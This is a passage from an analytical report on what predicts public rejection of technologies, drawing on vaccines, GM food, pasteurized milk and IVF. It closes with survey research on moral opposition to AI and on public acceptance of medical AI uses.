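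Officials have more influence over how an outbreak ends. The country's measles elimination status was also threatened in 2019, when an outbreak spread through close-knit communities in and around New York City. Officials required vaccination, fined parents who refused and closed schools, and nurses gave 60,000 doses of MMR within a few months. President Trump and the CDC's director urged parents to vaccinate. Michaud finds little evidence that the states with the worst outbreaks in 2025 took such measures. In January 2026 the CDC's deputy director called the outbreaks "just the cost of doing business." The CDC's current director has since called MMR "absolutely safe," and in October the agency offered states $100 million for their measles response.

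### How official bodies can cause refusal

Japan's health ministry caused refusal by withdrawing its advice, whereas officials in the United States have mostly added to existing doubts. In autumn 2025 the CDC stopped recommending the COVID-19 vaccine to everyone, and in November it changed its website to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism was not based on evidence. According to CIDRAP, 63% of the adults who had heard of the COVID-19 change said it had not influenced their own decision, but four in ten said it made them less confident in the administration's other vaccine advice.

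Polls from early 2026 show how the parties differ (CMM, *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines*, 2026; KFF, 2026; CIDRAP, *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, 2026; PBS, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for diseases such as measles are safe for children | 92% | 81% | CMM |
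| Trusts the CDC for reliable vaccine information | 55% | 43% | KFF |
| Trusts federal advice on childhood vaccines | 66% | 63% | CIDRAP |
| Approves of what federal health agencies have done | 14% | 80% | PBS |

Republicans largely approve of the agencies' actions, yet fewer than half trust the CDC on vaccines, and that share had barely changed since September 2025. This suggests Kennedy has not restored their confidence. Trust has instead collapsed among Democrats, 88% of whom trusted the CDC on vaccines in September 2023.

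In 2026, a Democrat may distrust the CDC because it recommends too few vaccines. Among all adults, 35% had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidelines than in the CDC's, and 8% had more confidence in the CDC's. Lower trust in a government agency therefore does not always lead people to refuse vaccines, and a forecaster who assumed it did would predict far too much refusal among Democrats.

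Official doubts probably matter most to parents who have not made up their minds. KFF found that nearly half of the parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines were in a "mixed middle", unsure about many common false claims. About half of all parents mistakenly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, and the president has now told them the same thing. Spacing out vaccines adds visits that a busy family can miss and leaves the child unprotected in the meantime.

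Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell from 79% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports slightly more encouraging results from the newest Gallup poll. More than seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, though views are less favorable than in past decades, especially among Republicans.

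### Models of vaccine hesitancy

In 2014 a WHO working group defined vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccination even though it is available, and explained it with the "3 Cs" model. Confidence is trust in the vaccine, in those who deliver it and in those who set the policy. Complacency is the feeling that the disease is not dangerous enough to bother vaccinating against. Convenience covers cost, distance and ease of access.

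Betsch and colleagues (2018) extended this to five. They replaced convenience with the broader term constraints, and added calculation (how much a person searches for and weighs information) and collective responsibility (willingness to get vaccinated to protect others). A later seven-part version added conspiracy beliefs and compliance (support for penalizing people who refuse). The WHO now uses a scheme that gives more weight to social influence, such as recommendations from friends, family and health workers.

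If confidence matters, a scare that discredits an institution should also reduce uptake of its other vaccines, as happened in the Philippines. If complacency matters, refusal should rise as a disease becomes rare and fall when it returns. Uptake of MMR rose by 55% during New Mexico's measles outbreak in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). That supports the complacency prediction, although health workers were also running a vaccination campaign at the time. Outbreaks may raise uptake only locally, since YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) reports that few Americans worry about measles affecting their own family.

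If convenience affects uptake, fewer people will get vaccinated when it takes more effort, even if nobody's opinion changes. Japan's missing invitations fit this explanation, but confidence fell at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the United States, parents who reject vaccine recommendations mostly cite side effects, not trouble getting the shots, according to The Spokesman-Review. Sending mobile clinics to those parents would probably achieve little.

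The models classify reasons for refusal better than they predict refusal. Much of their support comes from surveys that ask about confidence and intentions together, so people who have already decided to refuse may report low confidence to justify the decision. The models also measure confidence but not whether it is warranted, so a parent who refused RotaShield after the CDC's warning would have scored as hesitant despite having a good reason to refuse.

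The clearest reason to expect that patients will treat AI-enabled medicine differently from vaccines is that sick people are less complacent about disease. Parents decide about vaccines for healthy children, to prevent diseases that most of them have never seen. A person with cancer who is offered a drug that AI helped to design can already feel the disease, and the danger of refusing is obvious. AI software that screens healthy people is more like a vaccine in this respect.

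## What predicted rejection

Much of the argument from past cases depends on the third premise, that identifiable features predicted rejection. Without it, nobody can tell whether AI-enabled medicine resembles GM food or the cellphone. Some of the proposed predictors describe the technology, such as how frightening it seems, and others describe people, such as how much science they know. These explain different things. For example, knowing which French shoppers dislike GM food does not explain why French supermarkets dropped it and American ones didn't.

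### Perceived risk

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a community club to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, but the laypeople's ratings followed it only moderately. *Rating the Risks* reports that three things predicted the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly: how much dread the activity inspired, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years.

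Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on nearly every trait. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, while an official safety study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) organizes such traits along two dimensions. Dread is high when people think a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. By 1985, Slovic had found that DNA technology scored high on unfamiliarity and moderately high on dread, as Gaskell, Allum and colleagues point out in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004). GM soybeans reached Europe about a decade later, so the theory did give early warning of the trouble. Dread may also spread from one technology to another. Siegrist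 (2021) reports a correlation of more than 0.52 between people's feelings about nuclear power and their opinion of the quality of irradiated food.

The "almost perfect" prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers predicted group averages, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. They also predicted ratings of risk, and people may still accept something they rate as highly risky. For example, laypeople thought motorcycles and handguns were highly risky, but Americans kept buying both.

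Vaccines are the worst fit for the idea that perceived risk predicts rejection. All three lay groups rated vaccination as relatively safe two decades before the MMR scare. If parents came to fear MMR only after a doctor and the newspapers warned them about it, perceived risk was part of the controversy and could not have predicted it.

### Perceived benefit

George Gaskell, a social psychologist, suspected that Europeans opposed GM food mainly because they saw no point in it. He and his colleagues held group discussions in ten countries, and participants asked why anyone would alter food when the shops were already full of it. Participants rarely used the word "risk" the way experts do.

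To test the idea, Gaskell and colleagues used a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents by whether they agreed that GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations. They then looked at how many in each group wanted to encourage GM food.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Would encourage it |
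|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

People who saw a risk were three times as likely to support GM food if they also saw a benefit. Gaskell and colleagues then controlled for trust, knowledge, education, gender and general optimism about technology. Each step up the five-point benefit scale raised support by 0.26 points on a four-point scale, and each step up the risk scale lowered it by 0.16. The model explained about 27% of the variation in support, leaving most of it unexplained.

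Gaskell and colleagues also found that perceived risk made less difference to support among people who saw no benefit. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, support was about 0.7 points lower for people who saw the most risk than for those who saw the least. Among those who saw no benefit, the gap was about 0.3 points. They suggest that people who see no use for a product don't go on to think about its risks. A simpler explanation is that support in this group was already so low that it had little room to fall.

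The 62% also needs care, because it leaves out everyone who answered "don't know" or was neutral on either question.

One survey can't easily separate perceived risk from perceived benefit, since people who dislike something tend to call it both dangerous and useless. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European review, describes preliminary experiments in which information about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky. Bearth and Siegrist (2016), in *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, pooled 26 studies of food technologies to find out which perception matters more, but the correlations varied so much between studies that the average isn't very informative. Cabelkova, Sanova and colleagues (2024), in *The moderating role of perceived health risks*, surveyed 884 Czechs and found, contrary to Gaskell's survey, that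 perceived health risks were the main driver of unwillingness to buy GM food. The two surveys may disagree partly because one asked what people would buy and the other asked what society should encourage.

In the 1999 survey, 69% of Americans called GM food useful, compared with 46% of Europeans, which fits the history of the two markets. *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification*, a meta-analysis of 70 articles, also found lower perceived benefit and higher perceived risk in Europe than in North America or Asia. But American shoppers gained about as little from GM crops as European shoppers did, so Americans who called GM food useful may simply have been expressing a friendlier attitude toward it.

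Golden Rice fits the benefit theory worst, because its developers designed it to help the people who eat it, but a court still stopped it. The children who might have benefited neither brought the case nor decided it. So a benefit probably protects a technology only when the people who would benefit have some say in the decision.

### Trust

Ngaire Woods argues in The Manila Times that people judge a technology by whether they think someone is managing it responsibly, because most of them cannot evaluate the science. Gaskell and colleagues have the best figures on this for GM food. They counted how many of three groups (government, industry and shops) each person thought were doing a good job for society on biotechnology. Each additional group raised the odds of seeing no risk by about 50% among people who saw benefits, and lowered the odds of seeing no benefit by about 20% among people who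 saw risks.

These effects are fairly large, but the measure is close to circular, because someone who hates GM food will naturally say that the companies selling it are doing a bad job on biotechnology.

Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues, in *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries*, avoided some of this problem by asking 5,973 people whether corporate interests corrupt science in general, and whether governments do. Suspicion of corporate influence predicted doubts about GM food and suspicion of government influence did not, which suggests that Woods's emphasis on trust in government is misplaced there. The corporate effect was modest. Predicted doubt was about 0.8 points higher, on a seven-point scale, for the most suspicious people than for the least suspicious. Both kinds of suspicion predicted the belief that vaccines cause autism, but only weakly.

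Trust is also hard to predict from anything else. Cologna (2025) found that its links with politics, education and religion vary clearly between countries.

Distrust can even push people toward a technology. Many Democrats who now distrust the CDC do so because it recommends too few vaccines. A century ago, people in American cities had good reason to distrust the farms and dealers that supplied their milk, which made heating it more attractive.

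### Knowledge

Scientists have long suspected that people reject technologies because they know too little about them. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. The participants then answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. On average, the strongest opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest.

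The gap in knowledge was smaller than the title "Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the ..." suggests. On a test scored from −45 to 45, each extra point of opposition on a seven-point scale went with a score 1.35 points lower, so the most extreme opponents would score about eight points below people with no opposition. In surveys in France and Germany, opponents again rated their understanding higher, but the fall in actual knowledge was too small to distinguish from chance. In older and larger European data, Fernbach and colleagues did find that knowledge fell as opposition rose in 20 of 25 countries. The correlation in that data was −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany, so knowledge accounted for about 3% of the differences in opposition.

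In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, a reply published by the campaign group GMWatch, Robinson (2019) objected that the study labeled opponents ignorant extremists. She is partly right, because a quiz about electrons doesn't measure the knowledge of a farmer who knows a great deal about seed patents. But in a follow-up survey, 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for concern, and the strongest opponents were more likely than moderates to do so.

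The most useful result for medicine came from a survey about gene therapy, which alters the genes in a patient's cells to treat disease. Strong opponents again knew less and thought they knew more. But average opposition was 3.07 out of 7, compared with 4.54 for GM food. The two samples differed (the gene therapy respondents were online volunteers), but the gap is large. Low knowledge may help predict who objects to a technology without determining how many people do.

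Teaching people does seem to change some minds. McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, followed 231 American undergraduates for five weeks while some of them learned the science of GM food from free online material. At the end, 68% of those students were willing to eat GM food, compared with 46% of the others, according to Ag-West's *Modifying attitudes on genetic modification*. Most of the taught students still saw some risk, but 27% saw none, compared with 16% of the others. The University of Rochester, where the study took place, adds that knowledge about GM food predicted attitudes nearly twice as well as general science knowledge. The students were earning extra credit and could probably guess what their teachers hoped to hear, and no campaign group was teaching them the opposite case.

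Science knowledge does not explain doubts about GM food in the places where those doubts are strongest. France and Romania had the highest average doubts in the 24-country study, and Rutjens and colleagues found no relation between science knowledge and doubt in either country. In Israel, people who knew more science were more doubtful. Fluoridation also had the most trouble in America's best-educated communities.

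### Politics and religion

Different groups of people reject different parts of science. The University of Amsterdam's *Scepticism takes many forms* (2017) reports that neither religion nor politics contributed to doubts about GM food among the North Americans studied. Rutjens, the psychologist who led that work, then tested the pattern in 24 countries. The researchers measured doubt about each subject on a seven-point scale and held the other traits constant.

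Religious orthodoxy was the main predictor of doubt about evolution, and conservatism was the main predictor of doubt about climate change, especially in the United States and Canada. Doubt about GM food was best predicted by a lack of scientific knowledge. The lowest possible quiz score predicted about 1.6 points more doubt than the highest. The belief that vaccines cause autism was more common among people who called themselves spiritual and among people who knew less science. The most conservative respondents scored only about 0.4 points higher on this belief than the most liberal ones, and the effect of spirituality was about the same size.

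These results are evidence against a single "anti-science" public that will reject each new technology in the same way, but they are rather fragile. Rutjens and colleagues measured doubt about each subject with one question and had about 250 respondents per country, two-thirds of them men. In the two Dutch studies in *Spiritual skepticism?*, scientific knowledge predicted doubts about GM food in one and doubts about vaccines only in the other. Spirituality was a more consistent predictor.

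Political predictors also go out of date. Rutjens designed the 24-country study before COVID-19, and Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools has fallen sharply since. A correlation as small as the one Rutjens found would have given a forecaster in 2018 little reason to expect this decline.

Political leaning predicted rejection least well for fluoridation. Voters in Portland, one of the most liberal cities in the United States, have repeatedly rejected it, and Utah, one of the most conservative states, banned it.

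### Timing and loss

Besides what people think, rejection may depend on when objections arrive and who is already using the technology. *Sustainable food and farming*, a chapter published by the International Food Policy Research Institute, compares four farming innovations that scientists favored and much of the public disliked: the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, industrial agriculture, synthetic chemicals and GM crops. Only GM crops failed to win wide use. According to the chapter, critics of the other three found political support only after farmers had benefited, when governments could no longer take those gains away. Activists opposed GM seeds early, so most of the world's farmers never had gains to defend.

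This fits the history of GM crops in Latin America, where the countries that quickly approved planting kept it. However, the chapter has only four cases, and GM crops differed from the others in more than timing. They were the only case in which campaigners could single out an ingredient and ask shops to remove it.

The argument also works badly outside farming. British parents had used MMR for ten years when Wakefield published, and uptake still fell. Woods gives the example of Germany, where public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima accident led the country to shut all of its nuclear plants, though it had used nuclear electricity for decades. Early use may protect a technology only if its users know what it did for them. People can't tell nuclear electricity from any other kind, and parents can't tell whether their healthy child would have caught measles without the vaccine.

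In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Calestous Juma argued that people resist a new technology more because they expect to lose something, such as income, power or a way of life, than because it is new. His best example is the printing of the Koran, which Ottoman rulers opposed for nearly 400 years because it threatened the religious leaders who controlled the text. The rulers relented when print seemed to strengthen their own power.

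Loss explains the behavior of incumbents, but it doesn't explain opposition to fluoridation well. Dentists had the most obvious income to lose from fluoridation, and they overwhelmingly supported it. Opponents did fear losing control over their own bodies, but if "loss" covers consent as well as money, almost any opposition counts as resistance to loss and the theory no longer predicts anything.

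### Why failures alone mislead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from technologies that people rejected or at least argued about. Suppose the public rejects five of 100 unfamiliar technologies. Someone who studies only those five may well conclude that unfamiliarity leads to rejection, even though the public accepted the other 95. To learn whether a feature predicts rejection, we also have to know how often accepted technologies had it.

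Surveys that ask the same people about several technologies can show which differences in support don't come from differences between people. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* compares Europeans' views of seven uses of biotechnology, from genetic tests and medicines to food. Uses that respondents saw as less useful were also seen as riskier and had less support. The same people judged both medicines and food, so their schooling, politics and governments can't explain why they supported medicines so much more. Trust still might, since people get medicines from doctors and food from supermarkets.

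*Consumer Response to Novel Agri-Food Technologies* (2011) reviews seven food technologies that the public accepted to different degrees. It finds that people worried most about those they saw as "bioactive," because the effects seemed unpredictable and hard to control. It also finds that seeming unnatural was probably not enough by itself to cause rejection.

Surveys measure attitudes, but most of the rejections in earlier sections came from shops, courts and voters. To understand those rejections, we need to look at technologies that overcame real resistance.

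### Pasteurized milk

Pasteurization heats milk enough to kill most dangerous germs without boiling it. Around 1900, raw milk in cities spread tuberculosis, typhoid and infant diarrhea. Danish dairies were already heating milk to stop tuberculosis, and in 1909 Chicago passed the first law requiring pasteurization, according to *Effect of Heat Pasteurization and Sterilization on Milk Safety*.

Some of the opposition to pasteurization came from doctors. *Pure Milk or Raw Milk?* (1914), in a British hospital journal, states that experience had shown pasteurized milk to be unsatisfactory for infants. *Raw or Pasteurized Milk* (1916), in an American medical journal, describes a hearing in Buffalo, New York, where several prominent physicians spoke against compulsory pasteurization and insisted that clean raw milk was better. The article takes no side, and notes that most authorities still thought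 heating made milk a slightly poorer food.

People had a reason to distrust heated milk. Heat destroys some of the vitamin C in milk, and babies fed only heated milk could develop scurvy. Doctors had learned from experience to add fruit juice to babies' diets before scientists identified the vitamin around 1930.

Experts disagreed more openly about pasteurization in 1916 than about the safety of GM food in 1999, and ordinary people knew far less biology in 1916. Pasteurization won acceptance anyway, partly because it helped dairies commercially. According to the 1916 article, dairies were adopting it voluntarily because it was a good selling point and because milk that kept longer was cheaper to handle on a large scale. European supermarkets had no comparable reason to keep GM soybean oil.

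The timing of the benefits also helped. Many parents in 1910 knew a family that had lost a baby to diarrhea. *Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk* credits routine pasteurization with dramatic falls in disease and infant deaths. *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law* says pasteurization contributed to a halving of infant mortality. Cities were also cleaning their water and building sewers in those decades, so pasteurization doesn't deserve all the credit.

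Laws often came slowly. Ontario banned all raw milk sales in 1938, eleven years after contaminated milk caused a typhoid epidemic in Montréal, and Canada banned them nationwide only in 1991, according to *Public health risks of raw milk consumption*.

About 11 million American adults still drink raw milk at least once a year and about a million drink it daily, according to *Inactivation of Avian Influenza Virus in Raw Milk Kefir*, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has proposed lifting restrictions on its sale. But raw milk mostly endangers the people who drink it and their children. Unlike the measles vaccine, pasteurization can keep nearly all of its benefit even when several million people refuse it.

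### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF) joins egg and sperm in a laboratory dish and places the embryo in the womb. It had almost every feature that supposedly leads the public to reject a technology. It was new and invisible, critics called it unnatural, and the worst imaginable outcome was a child harmed by the procedure. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing IVF, partly because it doubted the procedure was safe. Prominent ethicists in the United States condemned the research before any child had been born through IVF.

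Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born healthy in July 1978. In a Gallup poll that summer, about 60% of Americans favored the procedure. Clinics have since used it to help people have more than 10 million children.

The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, and many opponents object on moral grounds that healthy births do not address. In the United States, opponents blocked federal funding for IVF research, but private clinics went ahead with patients who paid for their own treatment. IVF could therefore spread without the approval of a supermarket chain or a majority of voters, and without treating a whole town.

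Opponents could stop IVF when they controlled the decision for everyone. Costa Rica's constitutional court banned it in 2000, and treatment resumed only in 2016, after an international court ruled that the ban violated human rights. In Alabama, where IVF already had users, the state supreme court ruled in February 2024 that frozen embryos counted as children under a law on wrongful deaths, and several clinics stopped treatment. Patients protested, and within three weeks a conservative legislature had passed a law to protect the clinics. This fits the IFPRI chapter's argument about farmers, that existing users help protect a technology.

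### Six cases against five predictors

The table below compares cases on five features of the technologies and their circumstances. It omits knowledge, politics and religion because these differ more between people than between technologies. "Suppliers" means those who decide whether to offer the product, such as shops, dairies, water authorities and clinics.

| Case | Feared at first | Suppliers or officials distrusted | Objections before wide use | Users could see the gain | Suppliers gained by offering it | Outcome |
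|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shops dropped it |
| Irradiated beef, US | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Little | Few shops sold it |
| Fluoridated water, US | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Many towns refused it |
| MMR, Britain from 1998 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Uptake fell, then recovered |
| Pasteurized milk, North America | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Became standard |
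| IVF, most rich countries | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Became routine |

Fear, distrust and early objections were present in the successes as well as the failures, so none of them distinguishes the two. Whether a technology had a visible benefit predicted rejection best. Whether suppliers gained from it was nearly as good a predictor and failed only for MMR, which some parents refused even though British family doctors earned bonuses for meeting vaccination targets. That exception makes sense because individual parents decided about MMR, whereas shops and councils decided about GM food, irradiated beef and fluoride.

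Six cases can't support much, however. If someone filled in a column by tossing a coin for each case, it would separate the successes from the failures perfectly about one time in 32, and at least one of five such columns would do so about one time in seven. A perfect match is even more likely in the real table, because anyone filling it in already knows the outcomes. The "partly" for pasteurized milk could reasonably be a "no," since a parent cannot see which illness the heating prevented. And if MMR counts as a success because nine in ten English children were eventually getting it again, then a technology with no visible gain succeeded too. The column for suppliers is weaker still, because the idea came from comparing these cases, which therefore can't test it.

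The third premise holds in a weaker form. Some features of a technology probably do affect its reception. The one with the best support, in both the European surveys and these cases, is a benefit that is obvious to whoever decides whether to use the technology. Dread and distrust, which people cite most often when they compare AI with GM food, have much weaker support once the successful technologies are included. Forecasts of how an AI medical product will be received should therefore start with who decides whether to use it and what that person would notice if it worked.

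Europe will soon provide a new test. The IFPRI chapter predicts that gene-edited crops will not meet the broad popular resistance that GM crops did, and that farmers will therefore use them widely. If acceptance depends on a visible benefit to shoppers, the prospects are worse, because most of these crops will again benefit growers first. If suppliers decide, much depends on whether supermarkets see any reason to avoid unlabelled food. The new EU rules apply from July 2028, so there is time to record forecasts before the outcome is known.

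## Moral opposition and whether evidence changes it

Some critics of a technology tell researchers that no product, however good, would win them over, so a visible benefit may not be enough for acceptance. Psychologists call a value "protected" when people refuse to trade it against anything else. For example, many people say that nobody should sell human organs, even if a market would save lives. Researchers count people as morally opposed to a technology if they agree that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits.

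### The question behind the figures

For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed an online sample in the summer of 2013 that matched the US population in age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this." Another was that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" of permitting it. The other two were that allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

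Scott and colleagues counted people as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolute, or 46% of the sample. Another 56 people said that they did not oppose genetic engineering but that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits, so some participants evidently misread the statements. The wording also covered animals, and a person who objects to engineered cattle may not object to engineered maize.

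Disgust seemed to set the absolute opponents apart. Participants read short scenes, such as one in which a woman eats tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. When analyzed together, disgust and anger each distinguished absolute opponents from supporters, but only disgust distinguished them from other opponents. When Scott and colleagues asked about fishing that kills dolphins, which 72% opposed absolutely, anger rather than disgust distinguished the absolute opponents.

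In three of the four scenes, readers felt more disgust when the eater did not know the food was modified. Scott and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suspect that readers assumed the sellers were being deceptive. Patients who find out afterwards that an AI read their scan might react similarly.

### Harm or disgust

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Among the absolute opponents, those who saw more risk in GM food supported legal restrictions more strongly, which would not be expected if they ignored consequences. The coefficient was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for the other opponents. The coefficient for disgust among absolute opponents was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Gray and Schein concluded that perceived harm explained over 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. That ratio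 exaggerates the difference because variance depends on the square of the coefficient, and the coefficients themselves differ by a factor of seven.

Gray and Schein call the answers in the GM survey "empty absolutism." To explain why people who care about harm would say that benefits don't matter, they compare the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, they argue, because people think of the practice as harming children and can't picture a version that doesn't.

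Their reanalysis does not rule out a role for disgust, though. Disgust at a food may lead people to think it dangerous, and so affect their views through perceived harm. Scott and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for this and put the total effect of disgust on support for restrictions at 0.34, against 0.55 for perceived risk. Gray and Schein also grant that disgust best predicts which opponents describe themselves as absolute. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data can't show whether people condemn GM food because they think it harmful or whether disgust makes them see it that way.

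Researchers also disagree about whether the emotion involved is disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, argued that the relevant trait was a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things, which is closer to fear. Inbar and Scott (2018) replied with direct evidence that people respond to GM food with disgust more than fear, and the two sides then argued about how to measure disgust. The outcome matters little for forecasting, because safety trials aren't designed to address either feeling.

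### Do people mean it?

Edward Royzman and colleagues then tested the prohibition question in five studies, reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*. They found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the question, could not validly answer it, or both. Once the researchers clarified the wording and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to near zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

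Screening out people who can't imagine safe GM food is a fair way to find out how many opponents hold an absolute principle, because those people can't give a valid answer about such food. But they are also unlikely to believe a safety study, so removing them probably undercounts the opponents who would be hard to persuade.

Misreading does not explain everything either. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans and gave supporters reversed versions of the opponents' statements, including one that GM plants should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters and more willing to donate to their side. Careless reading alone should have produced similar results in both groups. But the comparison is imperfect, because allowing something very dangerous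 sounds more reckless than banning something very useful.

The original researchers have maintained their position. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones said they disregard consequences. These people were also less willing than other opponents to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it. Royzman and colleagues doubt such statements, so the high percentages don't answer their objection. The reported differences in behavior are more useful because they suggest that the question does identify the most committed opponents.

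The 2016 article by Scott and colleagues tested persuasion directly only in a small pilot with 355 online workers. Some of them rated ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness among the poor, before answering the moral questions. In that group, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who answered the moral questions first. The difference was not statistically reliable, but with groups that size the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 4. McPhetres and colleagues found that five weeks of lessons on the science made American undergraduates more favorable to GM food, though students who sign up for extra credit are probably not the most committed opponents.

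The evidence supports a smaller claim than the 71% figure suggests. Many opponents of GM food feel strongly, and arguments about benefits do not easily move them, but few seem to hold a principle that they would keep even if they believed the evidence against it. Strong feelings were also a poor predictor of policy. In 2013, nearly half of the American sample wanted genetic engineering prohibited regardless of the benefits, while many packaged foods sold in the United States contained GM maize and soybeans.

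### Moral opposition to AI

Inbar also worked on *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues first posted in 2025 with two studies and later expanded to four. They began by measuring how often 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 used moral language. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about GM organisms and vaccines. AI ranked above both, but the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* doesn't give the size of the gap. Another version of the paper reports surges in moral language after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines show how journalists write, however, and an editor may use moral language about a subject most readers don't care about.

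The surveys of representative samples are more informative. They found that between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI, depending on the application. No application had a majority against it, whereas 64% of the 2013 sample opposed genetic engineering. Inzlicht likewise calls the people who moralize AI a loud minority in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

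Most people who opposed an application said that its consequences would not change their minds. The early version of the paper found this for three of four uses (art, companionship and legal work). Chatbots were the apparent exception, and they are the closest of the four to medical advice. The surveys used the same kind of question as the GM research, so Royzman's objection applies here too. Many opponents of AI companions may be unable to imagine a good one.

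People who moralized one use of AI also tended to moralize the others. A single underlying factor, meaning one unobserved trait inferred from how answers vary together, fitted the data best, and the researchers interpreted it as a general moral sentiment about AI. People who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons, which the researchers took to be justifications for a feeling. The answers are also consistent with the view Gray and Schein would presumably take, that these people oppose AI because they think it does harm.

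The strongest evidence that these attitudes matter comes from behavior. The researchers recruited some participants again, 75 and 573 days after the surveys, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who moralizes more than five people in six, used AI 42% less. Because the survey answers predicted behavior as much as a year and a half later, they reflect a real difference between people. That difference may not be purely moral, since people who condemn AI probably also have less practice with it and less confidence in its answers.

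None of the four uses in the early version was medical. Someone who refuses on principle to let AI grade an essay might still want it to check a mammogram. Whether moralization predicts refusal of medical AI is untested.

### A hundred uses of AI, some of them medical

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did include medicine in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 uses of AI, from a list of 100, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also ticked which of five descriptions applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. The table shows nine health-related uses.

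| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Creates benefit | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily assistant for people with cognitive disabilities | 5.62 | 36% | 83% | 11% |
| Monitoring health and booking appointments | 4.94 | 49% | 72% | 17% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 14% |
| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 38% |
| Decisions about one's own treatment | 3.73 | 77% | 35% | 26% |
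| Diagnosing mental health conditions | 3.10 | 82% | 30% | 39% |
| Medical advice with no health professional | 2.98 | 88% | 23% | 23% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% |
| Robot managing childbirth | 1.75 | 89% | 14% | 75% |

Roughly 70 people rated each use, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is very large. Drug discovery was on the acceptable side, but only 57% saw a benefit in it, compared with 80% for having AI order the groceries. The descriptions of robot surgery and medical advice specified that no doctor or other health professional was involved, so those two ratings can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of being left without a doctor.

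Medical advice from AI alone scored 2.98, yet participants reported more experience with it, counting both their own and other people's, than with anything else in the table. Disapproval and use evidently coexist, as they did for GM food.

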